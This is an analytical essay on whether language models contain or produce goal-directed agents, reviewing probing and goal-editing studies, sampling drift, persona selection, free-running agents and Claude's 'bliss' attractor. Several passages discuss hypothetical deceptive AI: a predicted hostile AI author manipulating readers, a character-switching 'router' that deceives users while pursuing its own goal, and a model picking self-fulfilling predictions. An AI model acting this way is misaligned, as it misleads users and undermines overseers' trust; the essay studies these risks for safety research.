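Suppose a model writes a news report about a thief who broke into a museum to steal a diamond. The model has to represent what the thief wanted, because that explains why he walked past the paintings. It has to represent the same thing when it writes a story in which the thief is still climbing through the skylight. A probe for wanting the diamond would probably succeed on both texts, even though the thief's goal determines what he does next only in the story. In the report, he is already in jail, and the reporter wants only to inform the public.

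A probe that finds a goal therefore does not show whose goal it is or whether anyone in the text is acting on it. The maze results have the same weakness, because a model that only had to describe the maze would presumably also represent the location of G.

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can represent a goal without acting on it. In each test message, someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. The last part of the message was identical in both versions. A probe identified which one the sender wanted with 100% accuracy in six models, even on new wording, while a classifier using only the words did no better than chance. Yet when the sender wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B offered unrequested feedback about a third of the time. Three of the six models often did this.

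Kwon then added activity along a direction closely related to the one the probe had found. This raised the share of Qwen2.5-3B's replies that respected the wish for recognition from 65% to 98%. At that strength, the edit could also override an explicit request for criticism.

This result complicates the obvious test for a pursued goal, which is to edit the goal and see whether the text changes. The sender wanted recognition, but the replier's behaviour changed. Likewise, if we edited the thief's goal from a diamond to a passport, the news report would change because the reporter would have a different crime to report. The experimenter has to check both whether the text changed and whose actions changed.

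### Editing the goal

An experiment on a much simpler network, not a language model, shows how such a test can work. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained by reinforcement learning to move a mouse through mazes to find cheese. The researchers found 11 groups of activations that tracked where the cheese was. When they raised one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, the mouse often went to the part of the maze matching that activation and ignored the real cheese.

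Editing the activations gave only partial control of the mouse. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. The edit also changed where the cheese seemed to be, which is closer to changing a belief than a desire. Changing the desire would have required making the mouse look for something else.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) came closer to this with a language model that wrote computer programs. The prompt listed several tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. The researchers found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one) whose output represented the next task. They could turn this output into a plain-language description of the task several tokens before the model began writing the code for it.

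They then copied the output into a run where the model was writing in a different programming language. The model carried out the copied task up to 96% of the time, using code suited to the new language. An edit that only made certain words more likely couldn't easily do this, because the same task needs different words in each language. But a second model judged success, and it gave credit for partial matches.

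A character in a story would need a harder test. Suppose an experimenter changes the thief's goal from the diamond to a passport while he is still in the museum. The edit might only make the model mention passports more, or it might change what the thief is after:

| New situation | If the edit only adds talk of passports | If the thief now wants the passport |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in a safe and the passport in a desk | He opens the safe and thinks about passports | He goes to the desk |
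| The desk is empty | He leaves, or finds a passport anyway | He searches the office |
| He learns that the passport is a forgery | He takes it | He leaves it or looks for the real one |

None of these experiments edited a character's goal and then put obstacles in the character's way. Kwon notes that earlier work has steered what story characters believe, so the technique exists. The obstacles may be the difficult part, since Sen Sharma and colleagues say that models of the size they tested don't reliably persist when something unexpected blocks a task. By James's standard, that counts against saying those models pursue goals.

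A failed edit is also hard to interpret. Arghal and colleagues took activations from a maze with the walker or the goal in a different place and inserted them into a single layer of the original run. The walker's move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Replacing all the layers did change it, but that comes close to showing the model the other maze. The information may be spread over many layers, or the model may have backup components. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked their 122 heads from attending to the task description, the model could still do most of the tasks. It got much worse only when they blocked 250.

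For models that reason in writing, the written reasoning may be a better place to intervene than the activations. Okcu and colleagues found that editing activations gave them little control over the walker, but when they transplanted reasoning from a different decision, the walker's next move followed the transplanted text.

### Is there anything objective to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that internal evidence, like behaviour, can't provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. They argue first that very different mechanisms can serve the same goal, so a probe that detects one may miss the others. They also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse might search for cheese by looking for anything yellow, in which case nothing inside it represents cheese.

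To support the first objection, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. A classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each network had learned.

The experiment is weak evidence against the probes described here, because they read activations from a single model. Rajcic and Søgaard instead compared the raw weights of separate networks, which can store the same solution in different arrangements. But the general objection still applies to anyone who trains a probe on one model's couriers and hopes to use it on another's.

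A stronger point comes from a study of real mice, cited by Rajcic and Søgaard, in which the animals seemed to track their progress through a task rather than the goal itself. A researcher who searched their brains only for the goal might wrongly conclude that they had none. Something similar may happen in language models. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that a model keeps rereading the task in the prompt, compares it with what it has written so far, and works on whatever is left, rather than carrying the goal along from token to token. On that account, a courier's goal could be in the first paragraph of the story, and a probe might find only how much of the journey remains.

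The problem goes beyond probes if, as Abel and colleagues argue, agency always depends on the observer's frame. By a loose enough standard, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have that as its goal, and a rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. One observer may say that a working thermostat adapts because its output changes with the temperature, while another may say that it never adapts because it always follows the same rule. The causal test for agents also depends on the frame, since Kenton and colleagues say that its result is relative to the variables in the causal model.

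Looking inside a network still requires a frame. A researcher has to choose which tokens and layers to examine, what labels the probe may use, and how complicated it may be. The last choice made a large difference in the mazes. The probe that got 75.7% of squares right could combine activations in flexible ways, while a simpler one, which could only add them up with different weights, got 39.1%. Whether the model "has a map" therefore depends partly on how complicated a probe we allow.

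### What a relative measure is good for

A passenger sitting on a train is still relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Speed depends on what it is measured against, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Two people who measure it against the same thing will get the same answer, and they can use that answer to work out how soon the passenger will arrive.

A measure of goal-directedness can work in the same way. If researchers state the candidate agent, the possible goals, the baseline and the design of the probe, someone else can repeat the measurement and get the same result. Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept this. They are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit.

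However, the comparison with speed slightly overstates how well defined an agent's frame is. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues say an agent's frame has yet to be defined mathematically. Until it is, researchers can at best try several reasonable frames. If the edit sends the thief to the desk whichever layer the experimenter changes and however the office is laid out, the result doesn't depend much on those choices. A repeatable result can still concern the wrong candidate, as when a probe for the thief's goal works perfectly on the reporter's article.

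Internal evidence is most useful when the observed behaviour doesn't settle the question. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, a forum post, argues that we care about the range of things a goal-directed system might do, but that knowing its structure is probably the only practical way to predict what it will do. For example, a probe could suggest which of the two couriers whose choices differ only in fog believes that the ferry will run, before any foggy scene is written. An experimenter could then edit that belief, write a foggy morning, and see whether the courier still heads for the pier.

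## How could an agent appear in a simulation that did not ask for one?

A prompt for a storm bulletin may mention no agents, yet the tenth paragraph of the output quotes a mayor who wants the town evacuated. The text now describes an agent. The mayor steers the text only if what comes later depends on what he wants, for example if buses arrive because he ordered them. He affects the world only if someone reads the bulletin and packs a bag, or if a program carries out an order in the text. One of these can happen without the others. A history book, for example, describes thousands of agents, but what they want doesn't determine what the book says next.

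### Somebody turns up

Documents about storms mention mayors, fishermen and lifeboat crews, so a model that continues such documents well will sometimes mention them too. Suppose that each new paragraph has a 0.1% chance of introducing a character with a goal. The chance that at least one has appeared after n paragraphs is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which comes to 1% after ten paragraphs, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. The model needn't have any leaning towards agents for this to happen.

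In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) apply similar arithmetic to separate texts. If each text has an independent chance p of containing a deceptive AI, they expect the first one to appear after about 1/p texts. They add that the chances may not be independent. If the model already assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to such an AI existing in the world it describes, generating more texts doesn't change the chance of encountering one.

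Paragraphs may not be independent either. Suppose that a tenth of storm bulletins come from a local paper, where each paragraph has a 1% chance of introducing a character, and the rest come from an automatic station that never mentions people. The average chance is still 0.1% per paragraph at the start, but after 1,000 paragraphs only about 10% of the bulletins contain a character.

An experimenter can check how much such a character steers the simulation by changing what the character wants. In one version the mayor wants the town evacuated, and in another he wants the tourists to stay. If only his statements and the movements of the buses change, he has the influence a mayor should have. If the storm's track changes too, something other than the mayor is responsible.

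### A document by a machine

Hubinger and colleagues worry more about who seems to be writing. They treat a language model as a predictor of the text its developers' methods would collect from the world, and AI systems write more and more of that text. A prompt can therefore imply an AI author without mentioning one. For example, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely the work of exceptional people in 1990, but almost certainly that of computers by 2022.

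To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that computers played only one in 1,000 of the games in an archive. Half of their games reach some very high standard, compared with one in 100,000 of the games between people. The share of games at that standard that computers played is

(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 98%

so a model that continues one of them should play like a computer.

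Hubinger and colleagues saw a hint of this in a version of GPT-3.5. It wrote a bland article about the future of AI and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author's name at the top instead, it gave "Sophia". The model may have predicted an AI author because the prose resembled machine writing. But it had also had further training that could have taught it to call itself an AI, and the position of an author's name at the bottom of an article may itself be a clue to who wrote it.

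Hubinger and colleagues worry about prompts that ask for something no person has achieved, such as a complete solution to keeping advanced AI safe. The model might infer that the most likely author is a deceptive AI that wants to manipulate its readers, and then write what such an AI would write. It could do this without being superhuman and without having seen text by such an AI. They compare the model to a human researcher who is doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence, and whose advice nobody should therefore trust.

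One remedy is to describe a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, perhaps because a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. This has limits because a sufficiently powerful AI that already existed could have faked the reports of the disaster. If the model assigns that possibility a 2% probability, a prompt describing events less likely than that may make it more probable that a hostile AI wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues also recommend never asking for work beyond what the model can do, since that adds danger without any benefit.

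The argument depends on the model reasoning well about where documents come from, and GPT-3.5 did this badly. It often judged newspaper articles authentic if they were dated before 2022 and fake if dated later, which makes some sense. But it also accepted as authentic a July article about snow in New York. Current models are far more capable, so this is weak evidence about them.

A bigger gap in the argument is that most machine authors have no hidden plans. Machines write product descriptions and sports results, and the most likely machine author of a storm bulletin is a program that fills numbers into a template. Such a program isn't an agent. An author with a plan would steer the text, as the implied author of the disaster story does. An experimenter could look for such an author by asking for the safety solution twice, once for a laboratory that will build from it and once for a locked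 archive. If both versions contain the same errors, the errors are probably ordinary mistakes.

### Does sampling push a text towards agents?

The agents discussed so far appear because the model predicts them in documents of that kind. Sampling one token after another might also create them. Each token becomes part of the context, so a faint hint of an agent could lead to a stronger hint, and so on until an agent controls the text. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, the hints can't grow stronger on average.

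Let h be the hypothesis that an agent is producing the text, c the text so far and x the next token. Before the loop draws x, the probability of an agent is P(h | c). Afterwards it is P(h | c, x). To find its average value after the draw, we weight each possible result by the probability of that token:

Σ P(x | c) P(h | c, x) = Σ P(x, h | c) = P(h | c)

The first step follows from the definition of conditional probability. The second adds up the probabilities of h occurring with each possible token, which gives the probability of h.

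Suppose there is a 10% chance that the text so far is an agent's. If it is, the next word is "I" with probability 0.8, and if it isn't, with probability 0.1. Then

P("I") = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

P(agent | "I") = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

P(agent | another word) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4%

The word "I" raises the probability of an agent to 47%, but it comes up only 17% of the time. Without it, the probability falls to 2.4%. The average is 0.17 × 47% + 0.83 × 2.4%, which is 10% again.

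Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. It can still change a lot within a single text. If the evidence keeps accumulating, about one text in ten will turn out to be clearly an agent's, and the rest clearly not. Someone who reads only the agent's text may think that an agent took over a neutral text. Someone who generates 100 texts and posts the most striking one will give thousands of readers the same impression.

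The earlier figure of 63% is consistent with this result. The chance that a character has already appeared rises with every paragraph, but the chance that one will appear by paragraph 1,000 starts at 63% and stays there on average.

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*. At each step, they take the difference between the token drawn and the probabilities the model gave. These differences sum to zero on average, whatever the length of the text, so ordinary sampling doesn't favour any token beyond the probability the model gave it. The result holds however inaccurate the model is, so it doesn't rule out a model whose probabilities lead it to give every storm a personality.

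### Always taking the likeliest word

Many systems don't draw tokens according to the model's probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common alternatives. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. A low temperature shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and truncation removes the unlikely ones. All of these can break the balance between the 47% and the 2.4%.

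Suppose the only alternative to "I" is "The". When the chance of an agent is 10%, "The" has a probability of 0.83, so greedy decoding picks it. The chance of an agent then falls to 2.4%, and to 0.5% if the same choice comes up again. Greedy decoding picks "I" only when the chance of an agent is above about 57%. In a text that starts at 60%, "I" has a probability of 0.52, so greedy decoding picks it, and the chance of an agent rises to 92%, then to 99% after a second such choice. A temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, has a milder effect. Starting from 10%, the chance of an agent falls to an average of 4.2% after one choice.

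When there are more than two words to choose from, the starting odds alone don't determine whether greedy decoding makes an agent more or less likely. Suppose ten other words share the remaining 83% equally, so each has 8.3%. Greedy decoding now picks "I", the most likely word at 17%, and the chance of an agent rises from 10% to 47%, then to 88% if the same choice comes up again. An agent that was unlikely at the start becomes likely only because its first word was more predictable than the first word of the alternatives.

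Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily favour agents generally, since boilerplate is easier to guess than what most characters would say. Hubinger and colleagues found that an early base model tended to repeat itself and recite memorised passages under greedy decoding.

The effect can be small in practice. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) found that 78.6% of main characters in stories by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were female when sampled with the model's own probabilities, and 81.7% were with greedy decoding. The experiment measured gender, and there seems to be no comparable count of stories that contain someone with a goal.

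### How real models drift

The no-drift result assumes exact probabilities, but real models only approximate them. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models 50 results from a biased coin and let them continue the series. The flips a model makes up contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change its predictions. Most of the models passed this test over 25 further flips, but failures were more common over 100. The test is stricter than the sum above because it also assumes the order of the flips doesn't matter.

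In some settings the drift stops by itself. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one text. Its probabilities for the answers shifted over roughly the first five replies and then settled.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied drift in longer text in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They had base models continue encyclopedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models became less and less certain about the next token as their own text grew, but not when predicting text written by people. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally draws a rare token, cannot predict well what comes next, and produces something even stranger. For articles and stories, larger models were hardly any better. At the rate Cao and colleagues estimate, cutting the error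 to a tenth would take about ten billion times as much training data.

This is drift towards incoherence, the opposite of what an emerging agent would need. Training a model to follow instructions reduces the uncertainty, and in the largest models it reduces it too much. Too little uncertainty tends to make text repetitive, and repetition can look like persistence. For example, if a courier says on every page that the parcel must arrive, the model may only be repeating earlier text.

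### Characters who steer

In the online essay *A smart enough LLM might be deadly simply if you run it for long enough*, Mikhail Samin argues that drift could favour agents in particular. He accepts that an ideal predictor has no such tendency, but argues that a real network has limited processing power, so it must prioritise what matters most for the next token, and its shortcuts introduce small, systematic errors. Those errors may be harmless when the network predicts text by people, but they can build up when it processes its own output.

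Samin asks the reader to imagine being a character in a room with a microphone. The loudest word becomes part of the text, and the model then generates a new set of rooms that fit it. A character who understands this will shout. He might announce that the next two thousand pages are his inner monologue, or that a hat has appeared that makes its wearer cleverer, and the model may continue the text as if this were true. Characters who are better at this will have more influence over which characters come next, and their successors will resemble them. Samin thinks this could work like natural selection and end with a single capable agent in control of the text, whose goals are unrelated to those of the original characters.

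A small advantage would be enough for characters of this kind to gain influence over the text. Suppose that they begin with 1% of the influence, and that each paragraph raises their odds by 1%. They will have half the influence after about 460 paragraphs. If each paragraph lowers their odds by 1% instead, they will disappear.

Whether an agent appears therefore depends on the direction of the errors and on whether a character's gains pass to a successor with the same aims. The second condition is doubtful because once the hat is established in the story, any character can put it on, including one with different aims.

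Samin is not confident in the idea. He says that models might not be able to simulate anyone much cleverer than a person, that the text might be too unrealistic for a model to continue in the same way, and that the characters' intelligence might go up and down without any of them gaining control. He also assumes that the writing doesn't deteriorate. It did deteriorate in the base models that Cao and colleagues tested, so their results neither support nor refute his argument.

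Readers of the essay raised other objections. Samin had illustrated his idea with a simplified example of a model that mentions green objects slightly too often. The model might correct for the excess green in its own text, or it might treat that text as evidence that the writer loves green and add more. One reader asked why the bias would grow when nothing reinforces it, and Samin replied that he meant a bias in the model, not in its training data. The example shows how a bias could grow, but it gives no reason to expect that a bias towards clever, scheming characters would. Another reader pointed out that the model will keep making the same mistakes because its weights stay fixed and its context is limited. Samin replied that contexts may get longer and that a capable character could keep notes.

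Samin also explains why training wouldn't remove the effect. A model learning to predict documents never takes its own output as input, so training doesn't penalise what happens when it does. This is true of base models, but reinforcement learning makes a model write long texts and scores them. That could weaken the effect, or strengthen it if pushy characters happen to earn good scores.

One experiment supports the general idea that a trait can reinforce itself, though the trait it tested was incompetence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted mistakes in the record of their earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected, so some newer systems may avoid this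 kind of feedback.

The closest thing to one of Samin's characters comes from an anecdote. Dumas recalls stories collected by janus in which a character produces a magic book and declares that whatever is written in it will shape the story. The character then writes in the book, and the words do shape the story because they become part of the context. The character therefore seems to steer the text that describes it.

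Suppose a model writes a story about a book in which whatever anyone writes comes true. A character can shape the story by writing in the book, but so can a prophecy carved on a wall, which has no goals. To test whether the character is pursuing a goal, an experimenter could reverse the rule, so that the opposite of whatever anyone writes comes true. A character who wants a gate open should then write that it stays shut. If he still writes that it opens, the model is probably repeating a familiar scene about magic books.

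Testing the selection argument would require very long texts. An experimenter could have a base model continue the same bulletin for hundreds of pages, many times over, and count the characters on each page who try to influence what happens next. The experimenter should then compare these counts with counts from human-written documents of the same length, because characters accumulate in those too. If Samin's argument is right, the gap will widen as the texts get longer.

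### The Assistant outside its own lines

Assistant training offers a more direct route, because it gives a model one character that it plays far more than any other. In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues mainly claim that the traits of this character, the Assistant, largely explain how the trained model behaves. Each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would give that response.

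This explains some odd results. Researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because obeying a request isn't evidence that the character is bad. In another case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. So training can give the Assistant a goal that nobody chose, but it can also introduce something that isn't a goal, such as a historical period.

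It is less clear whether the Assistant also appears in text that isn't its own. Outside the chat format, Marks and colleagues generally get the kind of text a base model would write, such as the notebook file that appeared in place of a poem about cats. *LLMs roleplay characters* describes the persona selection model as claiming that training teaches a model to attribute everything it writes to the Assistant, which is too strong.

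However, they also report an exception. In a message they wrote, a user says that a coin will decide between two requests, with heads for a simple probability problem about dice and tails for a program for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it also favored the result that led to the task Claude prefers, including when that result was tails. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave both results about the same probability.

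A coin is as clear an example of a simulated process as a storm, and this one landed in the Assistant's favour during someone else's turn to speak. Dumas reads the result as the Assistant steering the text. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations and don't choose between them:

- The network has preferences of its own that match the Assistant's.
- The network has learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like.
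- The Assistant's traits leak into everything the network writes, although only the Assistant has goals.

A habit of avoiding harmful subjects might also explain this behavior. Given the opening of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no chat formatting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time. A filter with no goals could do that. The coin result is harder to explain this way because "tails" is a harmless word, so the filter would have to respond to what would come after it.

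The causal test for agents suggests a way to tell these apart. The message could say that the user will ask for the dice problem whatever the coin shows. If Claude still favours heads, it is probably reacting to the mention of poison near the word "tails". If the coin becomes fair, the earlier bias towards heads depended on the consequences.

The agent might be the part of the model that switches between characters, rather than a character itself. Marks and colleagues call this part a router. They imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Its developers train it to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could make Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, so the reader is deceived even though neither character has lied.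 Marks and colleagues suggest that a router could pursue a simple goal, such as keeping users engaged, that none of the characters has.

Researchers could give the same opening of a storm bulletin to a base model and to the assistant trained from it. If storms miss towns more often in the assistant's bulletins, assistant training has changed the simulated weather. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the model is behaving like the Assistant. Researchers could look for the cause of the change by monitoring that direction while the model writes about the storm. A high reading would suggest that the Assistant is involved, but it could also mean only that the model is simulating a forecaster, who is a helpful professional like the Assistant.

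### From the page to the world

Even an agent that firmly controls a text can affect nothing outside it unless people or programs act on what the agent says. For this reason, one commenter on Samin's essay thought his scenario plausible but mostly irrelevant. The commenter argued that people would deliberately give models goals and connect them to tools long before a runaway character became dangerous by accident. Developers now do this routinely, which makes accidental agents a smaller part of the overall risk but also means that such an agent may already have access to tools.

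A text can also affect the world without containing an agent. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a fall in share prices. Investors believe the prediction and sell, which makes it come true, although nobody in the text wanted prices to fall.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about a model that takes into account how its predictions affect the world and picks the one most likely to make itself true. They note that training on old documents neither encourages nor discourages this, because the model's predictions never influenced those documents. As a safeguard, they consider asking for predictions about a world in which a random number generator has decided that nobody will read the prediction. They are pessimistic about this, partly because the model may expect other AI systems to anticipate its answer.

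The same idea can be used as a test in the storm example. An experimenter could ask for one bulletin to be broadcast and another to be sealed in an envelope. The warnings may differ, because only the first forecaster has an audience, but the storm should follow the same track in both.

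## What do models produce when nobody assigns a goal?

An experimenter could test whether models add agents that nobody asked for by giving them text with no agent in it and counting how often one appears in the continuation. Few researchers have come close to this. Researchers more often tell a model that it is an agent but give it no task. That shows which goals such an agent adopts, but not whether an agent would have appeared if the model hadn't been told it was one.

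### Almost empty prompts

Kwon and Zou (2026) came closest to answering this question in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* They gave 16 models short openings that named no subject, such as "Actually," or punctuation alone, without the usual chat formatting. They collected 256,000 continuations of up to 4,096 tokens, and one of the 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, labelled each one by subject. Two models from outside the group labelled a sample of the texts, with similar results. The GPT-OSS models wrote mostly about programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%). The Llama models' most common subject was literature, at 9.1%. Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, and DeepSeek models wrote about religion more than the others.

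Subject labels don't show how many of the texts contain an agent. The share labelled as literature is a poor estimate, since an essay about a novel may have no characters and a maths problem may have several. The published examples do include agents. In a Llama text, a desperate woman called Aisling tells a man about the children she sees in her dreams. In a GPT-OSS text, someone works on a programming problem, considers another approach and plans the code, although nobody had given the model a problem to solve.

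The openings explain some of this. They are neutral about the subject, but many imply an agent, such as a speaker who wants something ("I want to talk about something") or who has a task ("Let's break this down"). Only six of the 36 openings were pure punctuation, and for those, mathematics and programming ranked near the top.

Assistant training is another explanation, because all 16 models had had further training of some kind. About 6.8% of the texts got stuck repeating a phrase, and over a quarter of the stuck texts from Qwen and GPT-OSS contained polite wording such as "let me know" or "thank". One GPT-OSS text kept thanking someone and telling them they were welcome, although there was no user. When Kwon and Zou put the chat formatting back, models often asked what the user wanted to think through.

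Unrequested speakers also appear in text from base models. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* tested two base models on prompts formatted as an instruction followed by a response. The models sometimes finished the response and then invented a new instruction. The speaker giving that instruction wants something, but the format is enough to explain why they appear, since documents with one instruction and response often contain more.

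Results from assistants may be a poor guide to base models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) sampled 50 replies to each of eight open prompts, such as a request to think of a food. The assistant-trained model repeatedly gave the same few answers, while the base model's answers were much more varied. Assistant training could also have produced the preferences that Kwon and Zou found.

Kwon and Zou have released all their samples, so someone could count the first-person speakers, characters and plans, starting with the texts generated from punctuation. The counts would be approximate, because Kwon and Zou cut off the least likely tokens when sampling, which can make agents more or less common than they would be under the model's own probabilities.

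### Characters who suspect they are being written

The best-known example of unrequested behaviour from an early model is anecdotal. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes stories that janus generated with GPT-3, in which characters gradually came to suspect that some kind of machine was writing them. The prompts contained characters, but nobody had asked for those characters to become suspicious.

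According to janus, GPT-3's characters most often began to discuss whether they were in a dream or a simulation after the model made a mistake. Suppose GPT-3 is writing a story set in Victorian England and has a woman take out a mobile phone. It then has to predict what would follow that sentence in a document written by a person. A human author who put a phone in Victorian England was probably writing about a dream or a simulation, so GPT-3 continues the story as if it were about one, and the characters start to question where they are.

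By then, the mistake and the explanation are both in the context, and later text builds on them. This doesn't require a character to have noticed anything about the real GPT-3. The same reasoning explains a case where GPT-3 repeated a phrase many times and then wrote that the text was about GPT-2, its predecessor. The training documents included discussions of GPT-2 getting stuck in loops, so a loop was evidence that the document was one of those discussions.

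The most impressive story imitates Harry Potter fan fiction. A professor explains a kind of magical book that holds many possible stories at once, and a slide begins to type itself. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that this is a rigged demo. janus used Loom, a program that offers several continuations at each point and lets the user choose one, then picked a favourite from the results, and the blog quoted only the best parts.

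Choosing in this way has a large effect. Suppose that one continuation in five hints at self-awareness. The chance that ten in a row do so is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If a person sees five continuations at each step and picks a hint whenever there is one, the chance of a hint at every step is

(1 − 0.8⁵)¹⁰ ≈ 0.019

or about 1 in 53. A determined reader with a free afternoon could therefore produce a story that the model would almost never write alone. Some of the aim in the story belongs to the reader.

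### Agents told to do what they want

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave models the role of an agent but no goal. The prompt described an "autonomous, task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" that could do what it wanted. The agent worked in cycles, and its last message in each cycle became a note to itself at the start of the next. It could also store memories and write to a human operator, who answered briefly.

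Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 18 runs fell into three patterns:

| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok (1) |
| Running experiments on itself | 4 | Sonnet (2), Gemini (1), Grok (1) |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Opus (3), Gemini (2), Sonnet (1), Grok (1) |

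In one project, o3 read about how ants find food and proposed an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a scent that warns others away. It worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so it reasoned through the steps and found four bugs. In one experiment, Gemini predicted that it would begin the next cycle by writing to the operator. Instead, it began by rereading its notes about itself, and concluded that it couldn't predict its own behaviour in detail.

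The o3 run is fairly good evidence that the model was pursuing a goal, because later steps make sense only as attempts to finish what earlier steps began. The notes passed from cycle to cycle help it continue earlier work, as they would help a person. A stronger test would be for the operator to mention that somebody published the same algorithm years ago. An agent that wanted to invent something new should change its plans, whereas a model filling in the usual stages of a research project would go on to the next stage.

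None of this shows that an agent appears by itself, because the prompt specified one. The prompt also included the instruction that the agent "must proactively choose what to explore", so doing nothing for ten cycles would have violated it. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the training data.

The operator may also have influenced the agents. The Claude and Gemini agents sent the operator the most messages, averaging five to eight per run, and all of them studied themselves in some way. When an Opus agent asked what would count as winning, the operator replied that the game couldn't be infinite because the operator was mortal. The agent then spent its remaining time on how endings create meaning. GPT-5 and o3 wrote to the operator less and stuck to their projects. The conversations might have encouraged the agents' philosophizing, or philosophical agents might ask more questions.

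Szeider stresses how consistent some models were, but each model had only three runs, at a temperature between 0 and 0.2, which makes repeated runs from one prompt more alike. The low temperature didn't guarantee similar runs, since Grok ran at zero and still produced all three patterns.

Szeider also reports that no agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. This is weak evidence against the idea that any agent left alone will start seeking power, at least for 2025 models with few tools and only ten cycles.

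### Two copies of Claude

The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report that Anthropic published with it in 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had shifted to cosmic unity, Sanskrit, emojis or silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

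Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The model also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which it had a specific task or role.

Some other models do something similar. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran free conversations between copies of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the blissful state within the first half of the conversation. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't.

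The ending changes from one generation of Claude to the next. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of later tests by Anthropic, gives these figures for how 30-turn conversations ended:

| Model | Typical ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Bliss | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emojis | 66% |
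| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to stop | 55% |

The summary reports no bliss from the 4.5 models onwards. This seems to conflict with what Lopez-Sola and colleagues found for Sonnet 4.5, but the summary doesn't list Sonnet 4.5 among the models tested, and the two projects sorted conversations differently.

The endings changed while the type of experiment stayed the same, so differences in training are the most likely explanation. The prompt also matters. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told each model that it was an AI talking to another AI, and that it should follow whatever "calls to you" and engage "authentically". Someone asked to write a scene from that description might well make it about consciousness.

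### Pursuit or attractor?

In mathematics, an attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system settles into from many starting points. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble. Similarly, conversations that start in different ways can all end in bliss without anyone aiming for it.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) relay one possible explanation, that each copy answers its partner's warmth with slightly more warmth. If every message were 5% warmer than the one before, the thirtieth would be more than four times as warm as the first. Neither copy would have to plan beyond its next reply.

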